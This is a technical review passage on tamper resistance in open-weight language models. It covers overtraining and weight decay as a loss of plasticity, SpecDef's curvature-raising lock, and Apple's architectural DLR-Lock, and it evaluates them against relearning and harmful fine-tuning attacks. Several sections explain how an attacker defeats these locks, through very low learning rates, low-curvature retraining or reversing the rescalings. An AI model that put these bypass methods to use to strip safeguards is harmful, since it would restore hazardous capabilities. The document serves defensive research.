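The researchers called a head "lazy" if its average entropy was above 90 percent of the maximum, since it then does little more than average the text. They called it "collapsed" if its entropy was below 10 percent, since it then uses only a few tokens. Sometimes all the heads in a layer became lazy, or all of them collapsed. Both the 53-million-parameter model and the 106-million-parameter model lost plasticity, but the share of collapsed heads rose in the smaller model and fell in the larger one. A developer who deliberately made heads lazy or collapsed could not count on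 the model becoming harder to train.

### What longer pretraining does to fine-tuning

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger model, the billion-parameter OLMo-1B. Its developers had published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these checkpoints to follow instructions, using the best learning rate for each.

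Springer and colleagues found that pretraining a language model on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion improved the base model but made the fine-tuned model worse. The fine-tuned model scored up to 3 percent lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 2 percent lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a model pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in models with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

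To find out why, they pretrained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models pretrained on more tokens, and so did fine-tuning at the same learning rate. More pretraining makes a model better but also more fragile, and beyond some point the extra damage from fine-tuning outweighs the improvement.

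A formula from Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, shows what this damage depends on. After long pretraining the gradient is close to zero, so if fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, the pretraining loss rises by approximately

$$L(\theta + \Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of the move. Doubling the curvature doubles the damage, and doubling the distance quadruples it. Springer and colleagues found that for large changes the real damage is greater than such a formula predicts, so curvature is only part of the explanation.

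They also analyzed a simplified linear network that learns features one at a time. Each feature it acquires in pretraining is one more thing for fine-tuning to disturb. Learning the $n$th feature adds roughly this much to the damage:

$$(\sigma_n^{\mathrm{ft}} - \sigma_n^{\mathrm{pre}})^2$$

Here $\sigma_n^{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $\sigma_n^{\mathrm{ft}}$ are the strengths of the feature in the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks, so the damage is small if the two tasks are alike.

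### Sensitivity and inability to learn

A model that is sensitive in this way may still learn well. In the earlier example of cats and trucks, it may get good at trucks but bad at cats, which is forgetting rather than loss of plasticity.

OLMo-1B sometimes behaved like the sensitive network. When Springer and colleagues trained it to handle images, longer pretraining kept improving its scores on image tasks, even as the training did more harm to its language skills. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) describes overtrained models as more plastic than others, because they learn new features and forget old ones more readily. The Zyphra researchers, by contrast, count overtraining as a form of plasticity loss. They point out that their law predicts plasticity loss in a billion-parameter model starting at 1.8 trillion tokens, close to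 where OLMo-1B began to deteriorate. But one study measured how fast models learn a new language and the other how well they perform after fine-tuning, so the match may be a coincidence.

Sensitivity can still limit learning, because a learning rate low enough to avoid too much damage may be too low to learn the new task well. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned small models on six tasks, using the learning rate that worked best for each new task. Even at those rates, very long pretraining worsened performance on the new task in two of the six cases and general language prediction in four.

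The number of tokens may not be the main cause of sensitivity. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle where the loss has higher curvature, since training is stable there only at low learning rates. Rofin and colleagues examined two models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining. Sensitivity to noise in the weights stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply once it began to fall. In the 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point.

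Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. A falling learning rate also doesn't explain every result. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. The Zyphra researchers kept the rate constant after a short warm-up in each task, so a falling rate cannot explain why their models learned Vietnamese more slowly.

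*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that were pretrained without ever lowering the learning rate. These models had a higher pretraining loss than models with the usual schedule, but after fine-tuning they scored 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than the best of them. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the usual schedule led to curvature about two to three times as high.

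### Weight decay and later adaptability

Another pretraining setting, weight decay, has a similar effect. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimizer, the gradient first moves the weights from $\theta_t$ to $\theta'_t$, and weight decay then gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \eta\lambda\theta_t$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. Developers commonly use a $\lambda$ of 0.1.

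In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) compared values of $\lambda$ in models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters, keeping the rest of pretraining the same. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks: six in step-by-step reasoning, five in language and common sense, and one in safety. The table shows which of the values they tried gave the best pretraining loss and which gave the best average performance on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

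| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best $\lambda$ for pretraining loss | Best $\lambda$ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The model with the lowest pretraining loss was usually not the one that did best after fine-tuning. The clearest case is the OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter. Its pretraining loss was 2.6088 with a weight decay ($\lambda$) of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3 and 2.7064 with 1.0, but after fine-tuning, both versions with stronger weight decay did noticeably better at reasoning than the version with 0.1.

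This can happen because pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text like its training data, and is a poor guide to how easily further training can adapt its features to new uses. Han and colleagues found three differences that might explain the result. In models trained with stronger weight decay, a linear classifier could more accurately identify the topic or sentiment of a text from the model's internal activations. The matrices that control attention also had a lower rank, which may keep the model from fitting noise. Finally, the gap between the loss on training text and on new text was smaller, a sign of less overfitting.

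Han and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning such a model mostly adjusts useful features it already has. If so, part of its advantage is a better starting point, and its final score overstates how much more readily it learns. They also caution that the three differences only correlate with the improvement, although their experiments show that weight decay itself causes it. The Kempner Institute article on the study lists the effect in much larger models as an open question.

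### What the effects would be worth as a safeguard

In principle, a developer could use these findings to reduce a model's plasticity deliberately, by pretraining for longer, lowering the learning rate further or using less weight decay. None of the studies proposes this, so what follows is inference.

The effects are far too small to protect a model. A defender needs to make an attack many times harder, but overtraining lowered OLMo-1B's scores by only 2 or 3 percent. An attacker would hardly notice if a model were 3 percent worse at answering dangerous questions. The studies don't report how many steps each model needed to reach a given score, so recovery times can't be calculated directly from their results. But even if plasticity loss doubled the number of steps, an attack that now takes 30 steps would take only 60.

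The Vietnamese test also requires far more learning than an attacker would need. The model has to learn a language over about 9,500 training steps, while a few dozen steps are often enough to remove refusals.

Developers already do most of what this plan would require. They commonly lower the learning rate and use a weight decay below the best value for fine-tuning. Many also train small models for a very long time. Springer and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, well beyond the 9 to 10 trillion at which plasticity loss would begin in a model of its size under the Zyphra law. Open-weight models still lose their safeguards easily, so these practices do not offer much protection.

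Reducing plasticity further by overtraining would take a lot of compute. Extending OLMo-1B's pretraining from 2.3 trillion to 3 trillion tokens took about 30 percent more training. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the law implies that plasticity would begin to fall only after about 60 trillion tokens, although this extrapolates far beyond the data.

Reducing weight decay requires no extra computation. Han and colleagues found that values below 0.1 made little difference to pretraining loss, but in the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the best value even for pretraining was at least 0.5. A developer of such a model would therefore give up some quality by choosing a low value. The developer would also have to choose the value before pretraining, so this method cannot protect a finished model.

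An attacker could avoid much of the damage from sensitivity by training in a way that changes the weights less. According to the formula above, a model with three times the curvature suffers no extra damage if fine-tuning moves its weights about 60% as far. Rofin and colleagues found that low learning rates caused less forgetting even when models fitted the new data equally well.

Sensitivity is also partly reversible. Watts and colleagues took a billion-parameter model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, about 1 percent of the original amount, with a method that favors low curvature. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it forgot 31 percent less than a model that had received the same extra training by the standard method. Each step of the low-curvature method took roughly twice as much compute as a standard step. The extra training still takes far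 more compute than removing refusals, so most attackers would have no reason to do it.

Any loss of plasticity during pretraining would also affect the developer's own safety training, which comes before an attacker's fine-tuning. To test this kind of training, Han and colleagues fine-tuned models on 20,000 general instructions and between 300 and 2,000 safety examples, then scored the models' answers to 100 harmful prompts. Models pretrained with more weight decay than the default also did better on this test. A developer who reduced weight decay to hinder attackers could therefore make the model less safe even before an attack.

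These methods are also not specific to harmful tasks, and may even be least effective against them. In Springer and colleagues' linear network, fine-tuning does the least damage when the new task resembles pretraining. Similarly, in Watts and colleagues' experiments, reducing curvature helped least on a set of general instructions, probably because these resembled the pretraining text. An attacker who wants a model to reveal what it already learned in pretraining may also be training it on a task that resembles pretraining.

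Longer pretraining might also make refusals easier to remove. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that after further training, models tend to keep their pretraining behavior and lose what they learned in safety training. This tendency grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data, though the researchers did not test it through the whole of pretraining and safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes the tendency to models seeing vastly more data in pretraining than in safety training. It also describes experiments in which models with more safety training behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on harmful data.

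Growing sensitivity could have the same effect. The model learned to refuse in earlier training, and if it forgets more easily, it may forget that too. This is a guess, because Springer and colleagues measured damage to general language skills rather than to refusals.

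## Raising curvature without changing the model's outputs

Pretraining choices change a language model's plasticity by only a few percent, but deliberately raising the curvature of the loss can have a much larger effect. A developer can do this to a finished model in seconds without changing its outputs. The most developed method is SpecDef (Spectral Deformation), by Rosati and colleagues. When they applied it strongly in tests, ordinary fine-tuning usually wrecked the model within ten steps. SpecDef seems less effective against an attacker who trains at very low learning rates, and it also interferes with harmless fine-tuning.

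### Why high curvature forces small steps

The gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current weights. As the weights move, the slope changes, and the curvature determines how fast. Let $\ell$ stand for the loss and $L$ for an upper limit on its curvature in any direction. Then for any two sets of weights,

$$\lVert\nabla \ell(\theta)-\nabla \ell(\theta')\rVert \le L\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

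It follows that one step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ brings the loss down to at most

$$\ell(\theta) - \eta\left(1-\frac{\eta L}{2}\right)\lVert\nabla \ell(\theta)\rVert^2$$

Because of the term containing $L$, a larger learning rate does not always guarantee more progress. The guaranteed progress is greatest at $\eta = 1/L$ and falls to zero at $2/L$. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls this guarantee the gradient descent lemma and states it for rates up to $1/L$. *Pursuing Optimal Stepsize in Adaptive Gradient-Based Quadratic Optimization* (2026) shows that when the loss is a simple quadratic bowl, gradient descent does not converge at rates of $2/L$ or above.

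Prakash and colleagues' formula showed that a small learning rate slows progress most in directions where the loss curves gently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that if the highest curvature is $L$, the lowest is $\mu$, and the learning rate is $1/L$, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the condition number, $L/\mu$. For $f(x)=x^2$, $L=\mu$, and one step reaches the minimum from any starting point. Better algorithms reduce the slowdown but don't remove it. Nesterov's accelerated method has the best possible guarantee among methods that use only gradients, but on bowl-shaped losses it still needs a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt{L}$, so a 10,000-fold increase in $L$ would make it about 100 times slower.

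Rosati and colleagues considered other ways to slow an attacker down. One is to leave the model in a bad local minimum, a point where every small change makes the loss worse, but such points are rare in large networks and very hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the training. Another is to move the weights far from any that would suit the attacker, but pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for many tasks, and earlier attempts to push them away have not worked. Curvature is more promising because a developer can raise it without limit.

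### A model with three weights

Suppose a model has weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $v$ and produces two outputs, $w_2w_1$ and $v$. The target for both is 1, and the loss is

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_2w_1-1)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(v-1)^2$$

The product $w_2w_1$ already equals 1, so it stands for what the model can do now. The weight $v$ starts at 0 and stands for what an attacker wants to teach it. The curvature for $v$ is always 1. The curvature for the other two weights depends on how they divide the product between them, and the highest value at the starting point is

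$$L = w_1^2+w_2^2$$

If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both 1, then $L$ is 2 and the recommended learning rate is 1/2. Each step halves the error in $v$, which falls below 1 percent of its initial value after 7 steps. If $w_1$ is 0.01 and $w_2$ is 100, the outputs are the same but $L$ is about 10,000. The recommended learning rate falls to 0.0001, and the same reduction in error takes about 46,000 steps. Even the best fixed learning rate, which is close to $2/L$, takes about 23,000.

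The attacker could ignore the product and use a high learning rate only if its gradient stayed at exactly zero. The gradient starts at zero because the product is already correct, but rounding errors and randomly chosen training examples constantly cause small deviations. If the product is wrong by one part in a billion, a learning rate of 1/2 multiplies the error by about 5,000 at each step, and after three steps the product is off by about 125.

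The same method works in real networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) proves that in ReLU networks, scaling one layer up and another down by the same factor can make the highest curvature at almost any minimum arbitrarily large without changing the function. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) finds that in networks without activation functions, making one layer's weights small enough has the same effect. In the example, shrinking $w_1$ forces $w_2$ to grow because their product must stay at 1.

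Optimizers that choose a separate step size for each weight reduce the effect. With a rate of 1 for $v$ and a tiny rate for $w_1$, training in the example would take only one step. Adam, which most people use for language models, tends to move every weight by a similar amount whatever the size of its gradient. Moving both $w_1$ and $w_2$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes the product by about $2\delta$ in the balanced model and $100\delta$ in the unbalanced one. Adam's learning rate would therefore have to fall roughly 50-fold to keep the change in the product the same, compared with 5,000-fold for plain gradient descent.

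### Rescaling as a change of learning rates

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a general rule for such rescalings. Suppose a developer replaces the weights $\theta$ with $A\theta$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix that leaves the loss unchanged for every $\theta$. Gradient descent on the new weights then has the same effect as the following update on the old ones:

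$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,P\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t), \qquad P=A^{-1}A^{-\top}$$

The matrix $P$ is a preconditioner, which stretches or shrinks the gradient before each step. In the three-weight example, $A$ multiplies $w_1$ by 0.01 and $w_2$ by 100 and leaves $v$ unchanged. Training the unbalanced model is therefore the same as training the balanced one with a learning rate that is 10,000 times higher for $w_1$, 10,000 times lower for $w_2$ and the same for $v$.

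Rescaling speeds up learning in some weights and slows it down in others. It protects the model if the fast weights become unstable and the attacker has to lower the learning rate for every weight. But if the attacker's task can use the fast weights, and the learning rate is low enough to keep them stable, rescaling can make the attack quicker.

The rule is exact only for plain gradient descent, and it assumes that the attacker trains the rescaled weights. If those weights stay frozen, the rescaling doesn't change the gradients for the other weights.

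Rosati, Carbo and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. Attention heads compare tokens by multiplying a "query" for one token with a "key" for another. Multiplying the query weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the key weights by $\alpha$ leaves every comparison unchanged. The researchers trained the model with and without this rescaling, using stochastic gradient descent, to answer questions about hazardous biology. With $\alpha = 1/24$, the model needed 225 updates to get 60 percent of the training questions right, compared with 125 without rescaling. After 293 updates, the rescaled model's accuracy on new questions was 42.7 percent, compared with 60.0 percent without rescaling.

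They also rescaled a sister model that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had pretrained without texts on dangerous biology. With $\alpha = 8$, it reached the same mark in 125 updates instead of 150. These changes are small compared with those in the three-weight example, probably because most of the model's weights were not rescaled and could adapt to the task at their usual speed.

### From weight matrices to curvature

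The Hessian of a large network is far too big to compute, so a developer needs some other way to make sure that a change raises the curvature. Rosati and colleagues prove in their SpecDef paper that the largest singular value of a single weight matrix can be enough. The idea is easiest to see in a chain of three weights with output $f = w_3w_2w_1x$. The Hessian of this function contains the entry

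$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_3\,\partial w_1}=w_2x$$

A larger middle weight makes this entry larger, and the largest singular value of a matrix is never smaller than any of its entries. In a real network the weights are matrices, and the Hessian consists of blocks, one for each pair of layers. Many blocks have the form $ABC$, where $B$ is the weight matrix of a layer in between and $A$ and $C$ depend on the data and the rest of the network. If $\sigma_1$ stands for the largest singular value, then

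$$\sigma_1(H)\ \ge\ p\,q\,\sigma_1(B)$$

The factor $p$ is a singular value of $A$, reduced if $A$ is poorly aligned with $BC$, and $q$ is a singular value of $C$, reduced if $C$ is poorly aligned with $B$. If $A$ or $C$ has no component along the direction that $B$ stretches most, the right side is zero, so the bound is uninformative.

The researchers checked the bound on tiny networks with random weights, where they could compute the whole Hessian. In a three-layer network, increasing the middle matrix's largest singular value from 1 to 1,000 raised the Hessian's largest singular value from about 1.5 to 580 on average, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 309. In a single attention layer, the Hessian's value rose from about 2.5 to 1,400, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 261.

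The bound applies to the curvature of the network's output, which is only one part of the curvature of the loss. If $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives of the output $\hat{y}$ with respect to the weights, then

$$\nabla^2_\theta \ell = J^\top(\nabla^2_{\hat{y}}\ell)\,J+(\nabla_{\hat{y}}\ell)\,\nabla^2_\theta f$$

The bound controls the last term, which shrinks to zero as the model comes to fit the data. Rosati and colleagues consider this acceptable because an attacker starts with a task the model does badly on. The loss can also be sharply curved for reasons the bound doesn't cover. In the three-weight example, the product already matches its target, so the loss's high curvature comes entirely from the first term.

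### How SpecDef works

Any weight matrix $W$ has a singular value decomposition

$$W=U\Sigma V^\top$$

in which $V^\top$ and $U$ only rotate or reflect and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. SpecDef picks a few layers and decomposes the weight matrix of each. It multiplies the largest singular values by a number $\alpha$, which gives a new diagonal matrix $\tilde\Sigma$, and puts the matrix back together. It then inserts an extra layer directly after it to cancel the change:

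$$W'=U\tilde\Sigma V^\top, \qquad W_{\text{comp}}=U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top$$

Because $U^\top U$ is the identity, the two layers together do exactly what the old one did:

$$W_{\text{comp}}W'=U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top U\tilde\Sigma V^\top=U\Sigma V^\top=W$$

For example, suppose a layer stretches its input by 3 in one direction and by 1 in another. Multiplying the larger value by 1,000 makes the layer stretch by 3,000 and 1. The inserted layer then shrinks the first direction by a factor of 1,000 and leaves the second unchanged.

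In a network with ReLU activations, the developer could cancel the change in the next existing layer, because ReLU passes a positive scale factor through unchanged. Most language models use activation functions without this property, so SpecDef inserts the extra layer before the activation.

Much of the new sensitivity also lies in the extra layer. In the chain of three weights, SpecDef replaces $w_2$ with $b = \alpha w_2$ and inserts $c = 1/\alpha$. The Hessian entry for $w_1$ and $w_3$ is $cbx$, which equals $w_2x$, so it has not grown. But the entry for $c$ and $w_3$ is $bw_1x$, which is $\alpha$ times what it would be without the lock. The written proof that SpecDef raises curvature relies on a Hessian block for two original layers, where the factors $\alpha$ and $1/\alpha$ cancel. The conclusion still holds because the numerical checks use a block that includes the inserted layer, where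 the factors do not cancel.

By default, SpecDef changes the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Changing ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open-weight model, takes less than 15 seconds. Applying the method to every layer would roughly double a model's size.

Rosati and colleagues aim for a multiplier so large that any learning rate low enough for stable training is too low to have an effect. To choose it, they start from the lowest rate at which a model still learns. Computers store each weight with a limited number of digits, so very small updates can be lost to rounding. Many language models stop learning at rates below about one millionth, which suggests a multiplier of a million.

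In the researchers' tests, locked models worked as before. The table shows the changes in perplexity (a measure of text prediction, where lower is better) and in scores on four standard tests of knowledge and common sense.

| Multiplier | Perplexity | MMLU | Winogrande | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.01 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| 100,000 | −0.01 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
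| 1 billion | −0.02 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 |

### Results on language models

Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with two attacks. In the relearning attack, they took a version that had undergone training to remove hazardous biology knowledge and fine-tuned it on questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. In the harmful fine-tuning attack, they trained the model on answers to harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset. They used AdamW at five learning rates and repeated each run three times. A run ended when the model got more than 60 percent of the biology questions right or gave harmful answers to more than 60 percent of requests. It also ended if the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled, which they counted as collapse.

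The table shows the average number of steps before a run ended, at the lowest and highest learning rates. "Some collapsed" means that one or two of the three runs collapsed.

| Attack | Learning rate | No lock | Multiplier 1,000 | Multiplier 10,000 | Multiplier 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning | 0.000001 | 120 | 176, some collapsed | 13, all collapsed | 10, all collapsed |
| Relearning | 0.00003 | 33 | 10, all collapsed | 10, all collapsed | 10, all collapsed |
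| Harmful fine-tuning | 0.000001 | 293 | 33, some collapsed | 13, some collapsed | 10, all collapsed |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 0.00003 | 40 | 10, some collapsed | 10, all collapsed | 10, all collapsed |

A multiplier of 2,500 was enough to make every relearning run collapse at every learning rate tested. Accuracy on the biology questions stayed near the 25 percent expected from guessing. Harmful fine-tuning was harder to stop. At a multiplier of 10,000, some runs at the lower learning rates still did not collapse, and only a multiplier of a million stopped them all.

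The runs that did not collapse are a serious problem for the defender. Under the stopping rules, a run that ended early without collapsing must have reached the attacker's goal. At the lowest learning rate and a multiplier of 10,000, at least one run reached it in 20 steps or fewer, compared with an average of 293 without the lock. This may overstate the attacker's success, because the classifier that judged the answers sometimes scores garbled text as harmful. But Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that small multipliers can speed up training with optimizers like Adam, because larger gradients help as long as the steps stay stable. They intend the method only for multipliers large enough to cause collapse.

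The multiplier needed depends on which layers the developer changes. In a repeat of the harmful fine-tuning test with fresh random choices, a multiplier of 5,000 on five layers made every run collapse, while even 10,000 on a single layer left some runs intact at every learning rate. The type of matrix mattered more than its depth in the network. Changing a single attention output matrix by a factor of 10,000 kept harmful answers at or below 6 percent at any depth, but changing one of the matrices that expand the signal inside a middle or late layer left them at about 55 percent. A developer who picks layers at random may therefore get weak protection.

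For GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers used LoRA, a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Without a lock, the attack took between 193 and 580 steps, depending on the learning rate. A multiplier of 10,000 made every run collapse by the tenth step. With a multiplier of 1,000, the lock failed at the lowest learning rate, where runs ended after an average of 16 steps, compared with 580 without a lock.

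It is not obvious why the lock worked here. The additional matrices were attached to a type of layer that SpecDef normally doesn't modify. If SpecDef followed its usual procedure, the rescaled weights were frozen, and rescaling frozen weights does not change the gradients of the other weights. The collapse would then need another explanation, such as rounding error.

### Results on an image model

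Rosati and colleagues also locked Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates images from text. They started with a version that other researchers had modified to stop it from producing nudity, then tried to restore that ability by training it with LoRA on 50 images. A detector found 59 instances of nudity in the generated images before the attack and 311 after an attack on the unlocked model. The table shows the average counts after attacks on locked models.

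| Multiplier | 1 matrix | 5 matrices | 25 matrices | All 48 matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 371 | 420 | 332 | 335 |
| 1,000 | 408 | 230 | 138 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 313 | 271 | 0 | 0 |

A weak lock was no better than none, and may have been slightly worse. With a strong lock, the count fell to zero, lower than before the attack, which suggests that the attack destroyed the model's ability to make recognizable images. In a similar test with Van Gogh's style, attacks on models with the same strong locks produced only black images.

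The Van Gogh test is also the most informative about low learning rates. The researchers attacked each locked model and an unlocked one, then measured how much less the locked model's images resembled Van Gogh's style. A score near zero means the lock gave no protection. The table shows the results, in percent, for one of their three similarity measures.

| Multiplier | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.0000001 |
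|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 44 | −8 | −9 |
| 100,000 | 44 | 34 | −2 |
| 1 million | 77 | 50 | 39 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 77 | 77 |

An attacker could get past a multiplier of 10,000 by lowering the learning rate a hundredfold. The preconditioning rule suggests that this works because the lock acts like a much higher learning rate for some weights, which the lower rate offsets. A larger multiplier prevents this, at least for the learning rates in the table.

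This makes the results for Llama-3.1-8B harder to interpret. The researchers did not test learning rates below one millionth, because the unlocked model did not reach the target at those rates within 510 steps. But a locked model may well learn at rates that are too low for an unlocked one. The multipliers that caused every run to collapse may therefore not stop an attacker who tries lower rates.

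The researchers searched very low learning rates in a small experiment, in which a three-layer network learned to tell apart points on two interlocking spirals. After SpecDef locked the network, the best learning rate for Adam fell from 0.01 to 0.0000001. Even at that rate, accuracy after 1,000 passes through the data was 65 percent, compared with 81 percent for the unlocked network and 50 percent for guessing. So the lock can slow learning even when the attacker tunes the learning rate. But the network had just eight units per layer, so this is weak evidence about models with billions of weights.

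### Counting collapse as success

In most of SpecDef's successes, the model collapses. Rosati and colleagues count these cases as successes because an attacker gains nothing from a broken model. They take this rule from 2023 work by Henderson and colleagues on self-destructing models. The rule is reasonable when a user makes one attempt with standard settings.

A determined attacker still has the original file and can start again. The ten steps in the tables are the time it took to notice a failure, so little can be inferred from them about recovery time. Trying all five learning rates on a strongly locked Llama model would have taken about 50 steps in total, fewer than many successful attacks on the unlocked model. To show that a lock takes a lot of work to overcome, a test would have to find settings that work and count the work spent searching for them, as Sakamoto and colleagues' definition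 of adaptation cost requires. SpecDef held up better than ten older defenses in the same relearning test, and optimizers that correct for curvature did not defeat its stronger settings, but an informed attacker can still undo it.

### The effect on harmless users

SpecDef does not distinguish between harmful and harmless training. That was the intention from the start. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, which Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues presented at a workshop on AI governance, describes an earlier version that aimed to prevent convergence "on any downstream task". The workshop paper compares the lock to digital rights management, the technology that publishers use to prevent copying, and discusses whether laws against circumventing such technology could apply to AI models. The later paper lists the effect on all training data as a limitation.

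A company that fine-tunes a strongly locked model on its own records would therefore probably end up with a broken model. The lock would prevent the company from accidentally weakening the model's refusals, but only by preventing the fine-tuning the company wanted to do.

The lock may cause problems even for people who never train the model. Many users run open-weight models in quantized form, with each weight rounded to fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Rosati and colleagues tried to remove the lock by quantizing the model and found that this immediately made the model numerically unstable. They treat this as an advantage of the lock, but it suggests that users with no harmful intent could not quantize a locked model in the usual way either.

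The researchers suggest that later methods could tie particular singular values to particular kinds of data, so that only training on those data becomes difficult.

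## Making training expensive through the architecture

SpecDef changes the numbers inside a model and leaves its structure almost intact. Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple argue that locks of this kind are either easy to reverse or very hard to find, so their method, DLR-Lock, changes the structure instead. It replaces parts of a language model with very deep, thin networks that give nearly the same outputs but are slow to train. In their main test, ordinary fine-tuning needed at least 6.4 times as much computation and, with unoptimized code, took about a hundred times as long. Loss of plasticity accounts for only a small part of that delay, and anyone who rebuilds the original structure can share the result.

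### Searching for a lock by gradient descent

The obvious way to find weights that resist fine-tuning is to train for them. Suppose $\Omega(\theta)$ measures how hard it is to fine-tune a model with weights $\theta$. The developer then looks for

$$\max_\theta\ \Omega(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta) < L(\theta_0) + \varepsilon$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\varepsilon$ for the largest rise in loss the developer will accept. Sakamoto and colleagues call this search self-defeating, because the developer has to use gradient descent to find weights on which gradient descent works badly.

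They tested the idea on a two-layer ReLU network that recognizes handwritten digits. They trained it to preserve its outputs while increasing either the distance from the original weights or the trace of the Hessian, which sums the curvature in all directions. They tried 29 weightings of the two goals and three learning rates. No run greatly increased either quantity while preserving the outputs. Applying the curvature goal to only the first layer, or to a random 10 or 50 percent of the weights, did not help.

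Suitable weights do exist, because rescaling two layers, as in the previous section, preserves every output and increases both quantities. The developer could even follow a smooth path to them by increasing the scale factor gradually. But the curvature rises along that path, so a training step of fixed size becomes more likely to leave it and spoil the outputs. This may be why the search failed, although the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

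The experiment is also too small to show that every such search must fail, and neither quantity directly measures how hard fine-tuning is. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use ordinary training to push selected units of a language model into a range where their gradients nearly vanish. They report more resistance to fine-tuning than with older unlearning methods.

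### Three families of locks

Sakamoto and colleagues sort the existing approaches into three families: symmetry-based, barrier-based and penalty-based locks.

Symmetry-based locks replace the weights with others that compute exactly the same function. Rescaling two layers is one example. Another is to insert an invertible matrix $A$ and its inverse between two linear layers:

$$(W_2A^{-1})(AW_1) = W_2W_1$$

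A badly chosen $A$ makes both factors hard to train. But an attacker can multiply the factors together and split the product again in a standard way that doesn't depend on $A$. SpecDef, as Rosati and colleagues apply it to language models, also belongs to this family because it calculates its new weights directly and cancels the change exactly.

Some of these locks are weak even if nobody reverses them. In a test with two matrices, Sakamoto and colleagues multiplied one by 100 and divided the other by 100. Plain gradient descent then remained stable only at the lowest of three learning rates, where it made little progress. Adam converged at all three, though more slowly than before the rescaling.

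Barrier-based locks insert a module that makes gradients vanish or explode on their way back through the network. An attacker can remove a module that is easy to recognize, so the developer has to blend the barrier into the model by training. Training tends to produce smooth functions, which let gradients through, and a well-hidden barrier that does block them tends to make the model worse. *Gradient Immunity* avoids the removal problem only by assuming that attackers leave its barrier in place.

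Penalty-based locks come from the kind of search described above. Sakamoto and colleagues also criticize *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, whose method keeps the location of a sparse part of the network secret. They suspect that an attacker could find this location from the sizes of the weights or second derivatives. In that paper's tests, models with and without the lock both scored close to chance on two-choice tasks, so the tests can't show that the lock preserves quality.

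### What training needs that inference does not

To answer a question, a model passes signals through its layers in order and can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it. Training also has to work backward from the loss to find each weight's gradient. The gradients depend on the signals that passed through each layer, so the computer has to store those signals or recompute them.

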